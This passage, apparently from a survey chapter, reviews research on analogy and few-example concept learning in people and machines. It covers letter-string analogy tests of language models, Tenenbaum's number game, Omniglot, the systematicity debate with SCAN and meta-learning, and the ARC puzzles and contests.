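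Copycat needs only one example, and it can apply a concept in situations its programmers did not anticipate. But Hofstadter and Mitchell wrote its whole network of concepts by hand, and the network covers only strings of letters. When someone at the workshop asked whether a program could learn such a network, Mitchell suggested a method that generates programs automatically, but said it still required a lot of searching. *ARCANA* (2026) describes a system in which a language model's general knowledge replaces the network of concepts and short pieces of code replace the codelets.

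### GPT-3 against students

Language models learn about letters from text, without being given a list of concepts. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Webb, Holyoak and Lu tested GPT-3 on a large set of new letter-string puzzles and compared it with 57 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. The puzzles used six kinds of change, such as extending a sequence, removing a repeated letter or putting letters in order. Many had up to three complications, such as a second string that contained numbers instead of letters, ran backwards or had an irrelevant x after every letter. GPT-3 had no training on the task and saw no solved puzzles.

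GPT-3 did better than the students overall. Its odds of a correct answer were 1.76 times theirs, so it would have about a 64% chance of solving a puzzle that half the students solved. It also tended to do worse on the types of puzzle that the students found harder, with a correlation of 0.7 between its accuracy and theirs. Some puzzles required applying a change in letters to words. If pqr becomes pqs, for instance, then "cold cool warm" should become "cold cool hot". GPT-3 did well on these too, and Webb and colleagues concluded that it had an abstract notion of succession that it could apply in different domains.

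This result seemed to contradict Mitchell's conclusion, reached shortly before in 2021, that no system was close to humanlike analogy. But the alphabet is one of the most common sequences in text, so a model could know that d follows c without having a concept of "next" that applies to any ordered list.

### Reordered and invented alphabets

Changing the alphabet separates these possibilities. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, tried this first, using a made-up order of letters and larger steps between them. People's accuracy stayed high, but GPT-3's fell on every kind of change to the string except removing a repeated letter, which does not require knowing the order.

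Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, then ran a larger comparison. They made 28 alphabets by moving 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, and others out of symbols that are not letters. For example, if b and u trade places, the alphabet starts a, u, c, d and later runs s, t, b, v. If aucd becomes auce, then qrst should become qrsb, not qrsu. The full alphabet stayed in view, so nobody had to memorise it.

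On puzzles without complications, people got 75% right across all the alphabets, compared with 49% for GPT-3, 35% for GPT-3.5 and 45% for GPT-4. People did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models' scores dropped sharply, especially with symbols. The difference was smaller on harder puzzles because both people and models did badly. With three complications, people got 26% right and GPT-4 got 20%. Lewis and Mitchell's online participants also did better than the Los Angeles students on simple puzzles with the ordinary alphabet, so whether a model reaches human level depends partly on which people it is compared with.

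### Whether the models failed at analogy or at counting

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, offered another explanation for these failures. Solving a puzzle in a scrambled alphabet requires the position of each letter, and language models were known to be bad at counting through lists. GPT-4 correctly stated how far apart two letters were in such an alphabet only 10.8% of the time. It might therefore infer the right rule and still give the wrong letter.

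They tested this by giving GPT-4 a tool for writing and running code. Without the tool, it solved 21.7% of the puzzles. With it, GPT-4 did about as well as the nearly 200 human participants. A version that had the tool but was told not to use it solved 22.5%. Letting GPT-4 reason in words before answering helped somewhat, but it still did worse than people.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) printed one of the solutions in the preprint of this reply. The scrambled alphabet included the sequence k w b f z t and, later, q a h v g m. GPT-4 had to work out what kwbf becomes if qahv becomes qahm. It wrote code that looked up the positions of the letters. Counting from zero, v is at position 15 and m is at 17, so the last letter had moved two places. GPT-4 then moved f two places, from 6 to 8, and correctly answered kwbt. Nobody had told it to use code or that positions mattered. On another type of puzzle,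 it did not use code to measure the step between letters, assumed the step was one when it was two, and got nine out of ten wrong.

The experiment shows fairly convincingly that GPT-4 could find the rule and apply it once it had the positions. A possible objection is that the code turns an unfamiliar puzzle about letters into a familiar one about numbers. Webb and colleagues reply that people also use analogies to turn a new problem into one they already understand, and that GPT-4 chose the conversion itself. This is a reasonable reply, but people can immediately apply their concept of "next" to any list, including a new alphabet, without code, while GPT-4 had to construct a substitute for that concept.

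Difficulty with counting also does not explain all of the evidence. Lewis and Mitchell had found that the models could usually name the letter before or after a given one in the new alphabets. They also tested GPT-4 on grids of digits in which one cell is blank and the rest follow a pattern. Its accuracy fell from 81% when the blank was in the usual bottom-right corner to 48% when it could be anywhere, although GPT-4 could correctly say where the blank was. People's accuracy did not drop. These grids involve no scrambled alphabet, so GPT-4 had some weakness besides trouble finding positions in one.

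### Children and unfamiliar symbols

Adults have had years of practice with ordered lists, which might explain why they cope well with a new alphabet. Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, therefore tested 42 children aged seven to nine, along with 62 adults and four language models. The children, adults and models all attempted five types of puzzle in the Latin alphabet, in the Greek alphabet, and in a list of keyboard symbols. Part of the symbol list was `@ % ! ^ # ~ $ {`. If `@ %` becomes `@ ^`, then `# ~` should become `# {`, because the last symbol moves two places along the list. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers.

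| Group | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88 | 91 | 89 |
| Children | 62 | 66 | 67 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 63 | 48 |
| Llama-3.1 405B | 79 | 74 | 27 |
| Claude 3.5 | 68 | 62 | 46 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 60 | 39 | 14 |

GPT-4o easily beat the children on puzzles in the familiar alphabet but clearly lost to them on puzzles with symbols. The children made many mistakes, but no more when the letters were new. If the test of a concept is applying it to unfamiliar cases, the children had a better concept of "next" than GPT-4o did.

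Part of the difference again came from simpler skills, as some models had trouble naming the symbol two places after another, which several puzzles required. But Claude 3.5's score on the analogies fell from 68% to 46% even though it could find neighbouring letters and symbols about equally well in all three lists. Stevenson and colleagues suggest that the models' idea of an alphabet as an ordered sequence does not transfer flexibly to new material. The models also sometimes copied a change literally. If ab becomes ac, for example, they might turn gh into gc instead of gi. That answer follows a valid rule, but neither the adults nor the children gave such answers.

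The comparison put the models at an important disadvantage. Stevenson and colleagues limited each answer to ten tokens (words or pieces of words), so the models could not work through a puzzle before answering, whereas the children could take time to look along the list. The results therefore describe what these models could do immediately and do not apply to reasoning models.

### Reasoning models on the scrambled alphabet

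A reasoning model can now solve nearly all the puzzles in one of these tests. Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, tested five recent models on 1,200 of the scrambled-alphabet puzzles that Webb and colleagues had used, half with steps of one letter and half with steps of two. At its highest reasoning setting, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 99.2% of the one-letter puzzles and 97.3% of the two-letter puzzles, while people in the earlier study solved 51.5% of the two-letter puzzles. At its lowest setting, GPT-5.4 still solved 89.3% of the one-letter puzzles.

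The other models varied widely. On the two-letter puzzles, Kimi-K3 scored 85.3%, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 76.0%, Qwen3.8-27B 62.7% and GLM-5.3 only 29.5%. Several had particular trouble repairing a sequence with one wrong letter, and Qwen3.8-27B got only 3% of the two-letter puzzles of this type right. Such scores may understate what a model understood, because Long and colleagues counted only exact matches with the expected answer. In the preprint by Webb and colleagues, GPT-4 with code missed all ten puzzles of this type, but every answer followed a valid rule other than the expected one. Long and colleagues did not establish why the models in their study went wrong.

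GPT-5.4's result shows that at least one language model can handle a scrambled alphabet, but it is less clear how far this ability extends. All 1,200 puzzles used the same scrambled alphabet, which had been available online for years and so could have been in a model's training data. Long and colleagues also did not test any of the symbol lists on which children had beaten the older models. Researchers do not appear to have published results for reasoning models on those lists, or for the strongest models of late 2026 on any of these puzzles.

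### Variables inside a language model

The scores cannot show whether a model uses an abstract rule or a large number of associations between particular letters. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for the answer inside 13 models whose weights are public. They mostly used a simpler puzzle than Hofstadter's, in which the model has to continue a pattern of meaningless tokens:

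*iac ilege iac*

*ptest yi ptest*

*ks ixe …*

The answer is ks, because the third token in each line repeats the first. This pattern is ABA, where A and B are variables that any token can fill. In the pattern ABB, the third token repeats the second. Since the tokens are random, a model cannot solve the puzzle by remembering which tokens usually occur together. Llama-3.1 70B, the model that Yang and colleagues studied most closely, got 95% right after two examples.

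A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer contains many attention heads, small components that carry information from one position in the text to another. Yang and colleagues found that three groups of heads do most of the work:

1. In early layers, some heads turn tokens into variables. At the second "iac", they detect that the token matches the first one in its line, and they mark it as an A.
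2. In middle layers, other heads continue the pattern over the variables. They look back at the third position in each complete line, find an A both times, and predict that an A comes next.
3. In late layers, a third group turns the variable back into a token. These heads look up which token is the A in the current line and retrieve "ks".

To test whether the early heads represent variables, Yang and colleagues compared "iac ilege iac" with "ilege iac iac". Both lines end in the same token, but it repeats the first token in one line and the second in the other. When they copied the activity of the relevant heads from a run on one pattern into a run on the other, the second run's prediction shifted towards the answer that the first run's pattern required. They also disabled heads in each group, starting with the most important, and the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero.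 When they started with less relevant heads, they had to disable almost all the heads in the model to get the same effect.

They found the same three stages in every model that was good at the task, and only weak signs of them in the GPT-2 models, which were bad at it. The stages also appeared when models solved letter-string puzzles involving successors and predecessors, though some of the attention heads involved were different. These results are strong evidence that language models do more than match new strings to old ones. They also bear on the requirement that a thinker be able to combine concepts freely, since a rule over variables applies to whatever fills them.

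The mechanism is not perfectly abstract, because the heads that represent variables also keep some information about the particular tokens. Yang and colleagues point out that people's reasoning also depends on content. The bigger limitation is that the pattern ABA does not require replacing one concept with another, as the puzzle about xyz does. The experiments show how a model can apply the same rule to different tokens, but not how it could change the rule to suit a new case.

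Whether a network develops such a mechanism seems to depend on how varied its training data is. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch on similar patterns and checked how often replacing the internal representation of A with that of B changed the network's answer to match. This almost never worked in networks trained on 200 different examples and always worked in those trained on 100,000. In another experiment, they varied how many tokens always played the same role in training. When every token had a fixed role, the networks still scored almost perfectly on ordinary test puzzles, but the replacement hardly ever worked, because the networks had learned which tokens were A's and which were B's. Those with a small vocabulary failed when Li and Webb reversed the roles. Networks can therefore get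 the same score on ordinary puzzles whether or not they use variables.

The design of the network mattered much less. Even simple networks without attention heads developed variables if the training data was varied enough. The small networks also applied the rule differently from the large language models. They transformed their representations of A and B, while the large models used separate groups of heads for prediction and retrieval. Finding variables in a model therefore does not show that it uses them as people do.

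### Hofstadter and Holyoak on analogy in machines

Hofstadter had long argued that analogy is at the core of thinking, and he at first dismissed language models. In The Economist in 2022, he called GPT-3 clueless. When he and a colleague asked it for the world record for walking across the English Channel, it gave them a time. A year later, after the release of GPT-4, he told an interviewer that the progress of language models was overturning some of his most basic beliefs about the mind.

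Keith Holyoak, a psychologist who worked with Webb on the GPT-3 study, takes a position between these two. In *Have humans lost their analogical edge?* (2025), he accepts that models solve analogies about as well as students do and may have formed representations of concepts and relations similar to ours. But he calls their ability "parasitic" on human intelligence, because they learned it from text that people wrote, and human language is full of analogies. This argument concerns where the ability came from, so it does not show that the models lack it. People also learn many of their analogies from other people.

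Holyoak's other objection is more damaging to the letter-string tests as evidence of humanlike thinking. He argues that the important step in creative thought is noticing, without a prompt, that something familiar could explain something new, as a Roman engineer did when he compared sound to waves in water. In February 2025 he wrote that no AI system had yet done this. Letter-string puzzles cannot test for this ability, because the puzzle writer has already paired the two strings. Mitchell's example from July 2026, in which a model solved an open problem by connecting two parts of mathematics, is closer to what Holyoak described, although people had posed the problem.

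## Learning a new character or word from a few examples: Omniglot and SCAN

Letter-string puzzles mostly test whether a system can apply concepts it already has, such as "next" or "group". Learning a new concept from a few examples is a different problem, because the same few examples fit many concepts. The cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum used a number game to study how people choose among them.

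### The number game

In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, Tenenbaum asked eight people to imagine a computer program that accepts some whole numbers up to 100 and rejects the rest. They saw one or more numbers that the program accepts and judged how likely it was to accept others. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, they were nearly certain that it accepts only powers of two, even though all four numbers are also even and below 80.

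Tenenbaum explains this preference with Bayes' rule, which says how evidence should change beliefs. The probability of a hypothesis after seeing some examples is proportional to its prior probability (how plausible it was beforehand) times the probability of those examples if it is true. If the examples are a random choice from the numbers the program accepts, a concept that covers few numbers makes each of them more probable:

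probability of n examples = (1 / size of the concept)ⁿ

There are 6 powers of two from 2 to 64, and 50 even numbers up to 100.

Powers of two: (1/6)⁴ ≈ 0.00077

Even numbers: (1/50)⁴ = 0.00000016

Ratio: (50/6)⁴ ≈ 4,800 to 1

Four random even numbers are very unlikely to all be powers of two. After 16 alone, the ratio is only about 8 to 1.

The prior probabilities matter too. "Powers of two except 4 and 32" covers just four numbers, so it makes the examples about five times as probable as "powers of two" does. People ignore it because it seemed absurd before they saw any examples. Tenenbaum's model leaves it out. The model's 5,083 hypotheses are either familiar mathematical properties, such as being prime or a multiple of ten, or ranges of consecutive numbers. To predict whether the program accepts a new number, the model adds up the probabilities of all the hypotheses that include that number.

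This sum explains why people sometimes seem to follow a rule and sometimes seem to judge by similarity. When people have seen only 16, many hypotheses remain plausible. They gave most numbers middling ratings, but rated 8 a little higher than 9, and 17 higher than 87. When they have seen 16, 23, 19 and 20, no simple property fits all four numbers but many overlapping ranges do, and their ratings fell gradually with distance from the examples. The model accounted for 91% of the variation in people's ratings, compared with 74% for a version that used only similarity and 47% for one that always chose the narrowest rule.

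Eight people is a small sample, but Tenenbaum found the same pattern with words. People who saw three photographs of dalmatians labelled "blickets" took the word to mean dalmatians rather than dogs in general. A more serious limitation is that Tenenbaum supplied the hypotheses, much as Winston supplied his arch program's vocabulary.

### Characters as small drawing programs

A model can consider far more hypotheses if it builds them from parts. Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2015) built such a model for handwriting in *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction*. They collected Omniglot, a set of 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets, with drawings of each character by 20 people and a record of their pen strokes. Most of these characters are new to any one person, so people and machines can both learn them from scratch.

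In the main test, the learner sees one drawing of a new character and has to find another drawing of it among 20 characters from the same alphabet. Random guessing is wrong 95% of the time.

The model of Lake and colleagues represents a character as a small program for drawing it. It makes a character like this:

1. It chooses how many strokes the character has and how many short pen movements make up each stroke.
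2. It picks the movements from a library.
3. It decides where each stroke starts, which can be anywhere on the page or at the beginning, at the end or along the length of an earlier stroke.
4. It runs the program with small random changes in shape, size and position, so every run gives a slightly different drawing.

The model learned its library and how common each choice is from the characters of 30 other alphabets. Given a new character, it searches for programs that could have drawn it. It then calculates how probable each of the 20 candidate drawings would be if one of those programs had produced it, and picks the most probable. The reasoning is the same as in the number game, except that the hypotheses are drawing programs.

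The model's error rate was 3.3% and people's was 4.5%, although people answered quickly and had no reward for accuracy. A standard neural network for recognising images had an error rate of 13.5%, and one designed for this kind of comparison had 8.0%. The model's error rate rose to 14.0% when it could use only a single stroke instead of building characters from parts. When trained on five alphabets instead of 30, the model had an error rate of about 4%, compared with 22% to 24% for the standard network.

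Lake and colleagues then had people and the model draw characters, and asked judges which drawings came from the machine. Guessing would score 50%. The judges scored 52% when the drawings were new examples of a character seen once, 49% when they were characters invented to suit an unfamiliar alphabet, and 51% when they were characters invented freely. They scored 59% when they could watch the strokes appear. The 49% is an average across 35 judges, of whom 8 were reliably right and 10 reliably mistook the machine for the person.

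Few systems have done so well on several of the six criteria at once. The model learned a character from one example, recognized and drew it, and recombined its parts into new characters. But it worked only on handwriting, and its designers had built in the knowledge that characters consist of pen strokes.

### Drawing from one example since 2015

Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2019), in *The Omniglot challenge*, reviewed three years of attempts by other researchers. Neural networks had improved at recognising characters, but mostly on easier versions of the test. Many researchers took the candidate characters from different alphabets, which makes them easier to tell apart, and created extra training characters by rotating existing ones. One leading method had an error rate of 4.0% under those conditions but 13.7% on the original test, and about 30% after training on only five alphabets.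 No new model had attempted all five original tasks, which were recognising a character, drawing new examples of it, dividing it into strokes, inventing characters to match a given alphabet, and inventing characters without one.

Networks have since become much better at drawing. *Diffusion Models as Artists* (2023) found that diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture by removing the noise in small steps, came closer than older generative networks to how people draw after seeing one example. In *Latent Representation Matters* (2024), Boutin, Mukherji and colleagues narrowed the difference further by training a network to represent each drawing close to a typical example of its category, an idea that resembles prototype theory. They concluded that the gap between people and machines was "almost closed".

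That conclusion depends on how Boutin and colleagues measured the gap. They used other neural networks, not people, to score how recognisable each drawing was and how much it differed from the example, and they acknowledge that these scores may not match human perception. Most of their results also come from quick sketches of everyday objects. In their Omniglot tests, they held out only three characters from each alphabet, so the network had trained on the rest of that alphabet. In *Abstracted Gaussian Prototypes for True One-Shot Concept Learning* (2024), 20 human judges assessed a different one-example model. They identified the machine 57.5% of the time on average, so it was hard to detect, though not quite as hard as the 2015 model.

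A pen-stroke model from November 2026 shows how much few-example learning can depend on the way training is organised. Greydanus (2026), in *PenGPT*, trained a small network on almost 500,000 handwritten words. Given one to three words by an unfamiliar writer, it can continue in that person's handwriting, though this means learning a style rather than a new character. Its training grouped up to four words by the same writer, which gave it practice in learning from examples. A version trained on one word at a time was almost as good at single words, but its predictions got worse when it was given three words by a new writer.

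### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

People can combine a new concept with old ones as soon as they learn it. Someone who finds out what "skip" means also understands "skip twice". In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks cannot explain this ability. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, give a recent account of their argument, which runs roughly as follows:

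1. People's abilities to think related thoughts come together. Anyone who can understand "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" can also understand "Bill introduced Claire to Ann". This property is called systematicity.
2. It is no accident. Nobody understands only one of those sentences, so a theory of the mind has to explain why.
3. If thoughts consist of symbols in a structure, the explanation is simple. Thinking that Ann introduced Bill to Claire requires a symbol for each person, a symbol for introducing, and a way of arranging them. A thinker with all of these can also arrange them differently.
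4. A neural network does not have to represent the parts separately. It could have one pattern of activity for the whole of the first sentence and none for the second.
5. So the fact that the mind is a neural network would not explain why its abilities come together. At best, networks are how the brain implements a system of symbols.

The argument allows that a network could pass every test. Goodale and Mascarenhas imagine a language with only four sentences. A system could store all four in a list and use them perfectly, but the list would not explain why nobody who speaks the language knows just three. Fodor and Pylyshyn, quoted in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (Woydt, Wüst and colleagues, 2025), had "no principled objection" to networks as a way of implementing symbols.

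Some critics reject the first premise, saying that human thought is less systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn supposed. Paul Smolensky accepted that symbols explain systematicity easily, but designed networks that keep each item separate from its role in a sentence. The third premise is not secure either, because a programmer could write a symbolic system in which Ann can introduce people but nobody can introduce Ann. Goodale and Mascarenhas reply that such a system would need an extra rule, which would need a justification. Their reply is reasonable, but it means that symbols only make systematicity likely and don't guarantee it.

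### Learning "jump" without "jump twice"

For a long time, the debate relied mainly on thought experiments. Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, tested the question with SCAN, a large set of 20,910 simple English commands that a network has to translate into series of actions. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" means turn left, turn left, jump, walk, walk, walk.

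Lake and Baroni tested recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time and were then the standard technology for machine translation. When they trained the networks on a random 80% of the commands, the best one got 99.8% of the rest right. They then trained new networks on every kind of command for walking, running and looking, including "walk twice" and "run twice", but the only jumping command they included was "jump" by itself. That command made up about a tenth of the training, but the best network correctly carried out only 1.2% of the longer commands containing "jump".

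The same experiment with "turn left" gave 90.3% accuracy, probably because turning left is also part of other commands, such as "walk left", so the networks had seen the action in many combinations. They still made odd mistakes. One network could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not the shorter "jump right and turn left".

When training included 8 commands that combined "jump" with other words, the best network got 38.3% of the other "jump" commands right. With 32, it got 88.4%. The networks were therefore learning something general, but they needed dozens of examples where a person would need one. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) objected that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalisation, so results on it, good or bad, do not settle the wider dispute.

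### Practice on 100,000 small languages

Six years after SCAN, Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, announced that a network had met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. They also tested people, using made-up words that stand for coloured circles:

*dax* = red; *wif* = green; *lug* = blue

*dax fep* = red red red

*wif blicket dax* = green red green

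*dax kiki lug* = blue red

In this version, "fep" repeats a colour three times, "blicket" puts one colour on both sides of another, and "kiki" swaps what comes before it with what comes after it. To work out "wif blicket dax kiki lug", one first finds that "wif blicket dax" is green red green, then puts the blue of "lug" in front to get blue green red green.

Twenty-five people studied 14 examples, which stayed on the screen, and then answered 10 new questions. They got 80.7% exactly right. In about a quarter of their mistakes, they gave every word one circle, as though "fep" were also a colour. In about a quarter of the mistakes with "kiki", they kept the colours in the order of the words.

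Lake and Baroni trained a small transformer, the type of network used in most language models, on 100,000 puzzles of this kind. Each puzzle had its own randomly generated rules and meanings, so the network had to infer what "dax" meant from the examples in that puzzle. This approach is called meta-learning because the network is trained to learn. Its weights were fixed after training, so it could learn a new word only from examples included in its input.

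On the puzzle that people had solved, the best of ten trained networks got every question right when it gave its most probable answers. When it chose answers at random according to their probabilities, it got 82.4% right, close to the human score. It also made the same kinds of mistakes as people, though a larger share of its mistakes came from treating every word as a colour (56.3%, against 24.4% for people). These similarities are weak evidence of humanlike thinking, because Lake and Baroni had deliberately put such mistakes into the training answers, at about the rate people made them.

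The results on SCAN are more impressive. A network trained with a simpler form of meta-learning got 99.78% of the new "jump" commands right, while the same kind of network got less than 1% right after ordinary training. But the meta-trained network got none of the commands right when they required longer series of actions than it had practised.

### Whether the training supplied the skill

One objection is that the network did well because it was trained on very similar puzzles. Woydt and colleagues compared the 100,000 training puzzles with the 200 that Lake and Baroni had used to check the network during development. Ignoring which made-up word stood for which rule, they found that 179 of the 200 used a combination of rules that had already occurred in training. The network might therefore have remembered common combinations and worked out only which word went with which rule.

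Goodale and Mascarenhas tested what the network had learned by changing the puzzles slightly. They used a version that Lake and Baroni had trained only on correct answers, so deliberate mistakes in training cannot explain its failures. In training, every rule had produced between two and eight circles. The network could learn a new word for "repeat three times", but not one for "repeat nine times" or even "repeat once". Goodale and Mascarenhas also trained another network without any rules that produced four circles. It could not reliably learn to repeat something four times, although it had practised with three and five.

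The network was also unreliable with the same rules that people had learned. Goodale and Mascarenhas made 100 new questions from them and tried each with every assignment of words to colours. The network always got 51 of the questions right and always got 25 wrong. On one question they examined closely, it gave the intended answer 46% of the time. Shuffling the examples, as Lake suggested, raised this to 64%, but the order should not have mattered.

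Nobody has given these new questions to people, who might also find some of them hard. But an adult who can repeat a colour three or five times very probably could repeat it four times. The network had learned to handle new words within a familiar range of rules, which is much less than a general concept of repetition. Lake and Baroni had conceded that meta-learning alone would not let the network handle kinds of puzzles it had not practised.

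The best reply is that people need training too. Irie and Lake (2024), in *Overcoming classic challenges for artificial neural networks by providing incentives and practice*, argue that researchers underestimated neural networks because ordinary training neither rewards skills such as combining concepts nor gives enough practice in them. In their view, the method is meant to supply the skill through training. Greydanus's handwriting model supports their argument, because it could learn from a new writer's words only after training on several words at a time. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* also supports it, describing a network that could handle new combinations of colours and animals after training on many related tasks.

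This reply answers the claim that networks cannot learn to combine concepts, but Fodor and Pylyshyn had asked why people who have one such ability always have the related ones. Practice explains this only if everyone gets the right kind and it produces a general skill rather than a set of narrow ones. Lake and Baroni point out that children get better at learning words as they grow, and that mathematics and logic take years of schooling. But they admit that no child practises on thousands of artificial grammars.

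### New words and images in large models

Large language models might get suitable practice from ordinary text. Irie and Lake note that text often introduces something and then uses it, so a model can predict the later part better by learning from the earlier part. This would fit with Li and Webb's finding that networks develop variables when their training data is varied enough. A model that represents the roles in a pattern separately from whatever fills them has at least part of the structure that Fodor and Pylyshyn thought necessary.

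The direct evidence on Lake and Baroni's puzzles is old. Goodale and Mascarenhas take GPT-4's 2023 score of 58% as a sign that varied training had not been enough. But GPT-4 predates reasoning models, and the scrambled-alphabet puzzles show how quickly such a result can go out of date.

More recent studies have tested vision-language models, which are language models that also take images as input. *Would you still call this Dax?* (2026) taught these models made-up names for 90 kinds of object. The models could learn a new name from examples in their input, though less well when the object contradicted what they already knew. They also applied the names more widely than people did. But a change of shape mattered more than a change of texture for both models and people, so the models' new concepts were organised partly like people's.

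The same models have more trouble when they must discover what a set of images has in common. *Show Me Examples* (July 2026) gave them a few images that shared a concept and asked them to apply it to another image. They did surprisingly poorly. A network trained specifically for this task did better, even with concepts it had not seen in training, which again suggests that practice matters. *What Makes a Gavagai?* (November 2026) used one example of a concept and a few non-examples, much as Winston had done with his near misses. It found separate weaknesses in seeing the relevant details and in using the non-examples to rule out hypotheses. A low score on such a test may therefore come from poor vision rather than an inability to form the concept.

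### How much data a child and a language model need

These systems look less humanlike if their earlier training counts too. According to Irie and Lake, the best language models train on trillions of words, while children learn a language from millions. A model may then learn a new word from a single sentence, as a child can, but by those figures it has already trained on roughly a million times as many words as the child has heard.

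The comparison is not entirely fair to the models. Children also see, touch and move things, and other people respond to what they say, so the number of words they hear leaves out most of their experience. Evolution may have given them useful expectations about objects and people, which a language model has to learn from text. A language model also learns dozens of languages and far more facts than any child knows, and nobody has shown how much of its training it would need just to learn new words as well as a four-year-old.

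Even so, the difference is too large to ignore, and the smaller experiments show a similar one. People solved Lake and Baroni's puzzle without the 100,000 practice puzzles that the network was given. The Omniglot drawing model needed only five alphabets, but its designers had built in the knowledge that characters consist of strokes, and networks without that knowledge needed many more characters to do nearly as well. A learner can make up for a lack of examples with built-in knowledge or long earlier training, and present language models rely much more on training than children do. Language models can often meet the criterion of learning a new concept from a few examples after training, but not if the criterion also requires gaining that ability from about as much experience as a child has.

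## ARC puzzles: finding an unfamiliar rule

François Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, proposed that a learner is intelligent to the degree that it needs little experience and little built-in knowledge to become skilled at unfamiliar tasks. A Go program that beats every human may have needed millions of practice games, while a person can learn to play decently in a few dozen. The program is more skilled, but the person may well have learned more efficiently. A fair comparison therefore has to account for what each learner knew at the start, how much it practised, and how different the new task is from the practice.

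Along with the definition, Chollet published a set of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle consists of patterns in coloured grids and has its own rule, so remembering one should be little help with another. The rules draw only on core knowledge, such as the idea that a shape remains the same object when it moves, so people and machines can in principle start from roughly the same assumptions. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded with Mike Knoop, has run contests on these puzzles since 2024 and has added two harder tests. It now calls the original set ARC-AGI-1. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which the foundation defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently.

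### One puzzle, from examples to answer

Each puzzle has a few pairs of grids that illustrate the rule, followed by one or more new grids. The solver has two attempts at each new grid and must get every cell right, according to *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026). People see coloured squares, but language models usually receive the grids as digits. In this very easy puzzle, 0 is black, 3 is green and 6 is magenta.

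Example 1:

```
3 0 0 0 0        3 0 0 0 0
3 0 0 3 3        3 0 0 6 6
3 0 0 3 3   →    3 0 0 6 6
0 0 0 0 0        0 0 0 0 0
0 3 0 0 0        0 3 0 0 0
```

Example 2:

```
0 3 0 0 0        0 6 0 0 0
0 3 0 0 3        0 6 0 0 3
3 3 3 0 3   →    6 6 6 0 3
0 0 0 0 0        0 0 0 0 0
0 3 3 3 3        0 3 3 3 3
```

New grid:

```
3 0 3 3 3
3 0 3 3 3
3 0 0 0 0   →    ?
3 0 0 0 3
0 0 3 0 3
```

The first step is to treat green cells that touch as one object. Example 1 then has a column of three cells, a square of four and a single cell, and only the square changes colour. This could be because it is a square, because it is furthest to the right or because it is the largest. In example 2, an upside-down T of five cells changes colour. It is not a square and two other objects reach further right, so of these three ideas only "largest" still fits. The largest object in the new grid is the block of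 six cells at the top right. The answer is therefore the same grid with that block in magenta:

```
3 0 6 6 6
3 0 6 6 6
3 0 0 0 0
3 0 0 0 3
0 0 3 0 3
```

The second example rules out some hypotheses, as Winston's near misses did, but the solver has no list of properties to choose from and must come up with "largest" itself.

### From program search to reasoning models

The first contest, in 2020, drew 913 teams. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that the winner solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by brute force. People had written a library of small operations, and the program tried combinations of them until one turned every example input into the right output. For the puzzle above, it might find "separate the objects, pick the largest, colour it magenta". This approach dominated for the next three years. It has the same weakness as Winston's program, since it cannot find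 a rule that its library cannot express.

Neural networks took the lead in 2024 with test-time training. A network already trained on many puzzles gets a little more training on each new puzzle's examples, so its weights change for each puzzle. The examples are usually supplemented with extra versions made by rotating the grids or swapping colours. During that year's contest, the record on ARC-AGI-1 rose from 33% to 55.5%, according to ARC Prize (2024).

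In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% on ARC, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much computing. Chollet, quoted in Willison (2024), said that o3 could adapt to new tasks in a way no earlier GPT model had. GPT-3 had scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o had scored 5% in 2024. Less than two years before o3's result, Mitchell had doubted that GPT-type models would soon solve ARC. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public practice puzzles, but the test puzzles were different. The ability to reason at length seems to explain the improvement, because language models that answer immediately still did badly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026.

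The foundation released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It has the same format, but its rules often involve several steps, or symbols whose meaning the solver must work out from the examples. More than 400 people tried the puzzles, taking about five minutes per puzzle on average, compared with about 30 seconds for ARC-AGI-1. Chollet and colleagues (2025) reported in *ARC-AGI-2* that o3 scored only about 3%.

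Scores in the foundation's contests have since risen steeply, even though entries must run without internet access on four modest graphics processors and finish 240 hidden puzzles in twelve hours. In 2025 the best entry scored 24% at $0.20 per puzzle (ARC Prize, 2025). In December 2026, Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%, and four teams passed the organisers' 85% target, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

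*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another leading entry, which ran several copies of an open language model as agents, meaning they could take actions such as running code. Each agent wrote a program for the puzzle's rule and tested it in its own workspace. A further step inspected their solutions and revised the answers. The entry scored 87.22% on the contest's public leaderboard. This approach resembles the program search of 2020, except that a language model now chooses which programs to try and can write operations that no library contains.

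### How unfamiliar the puzzles are

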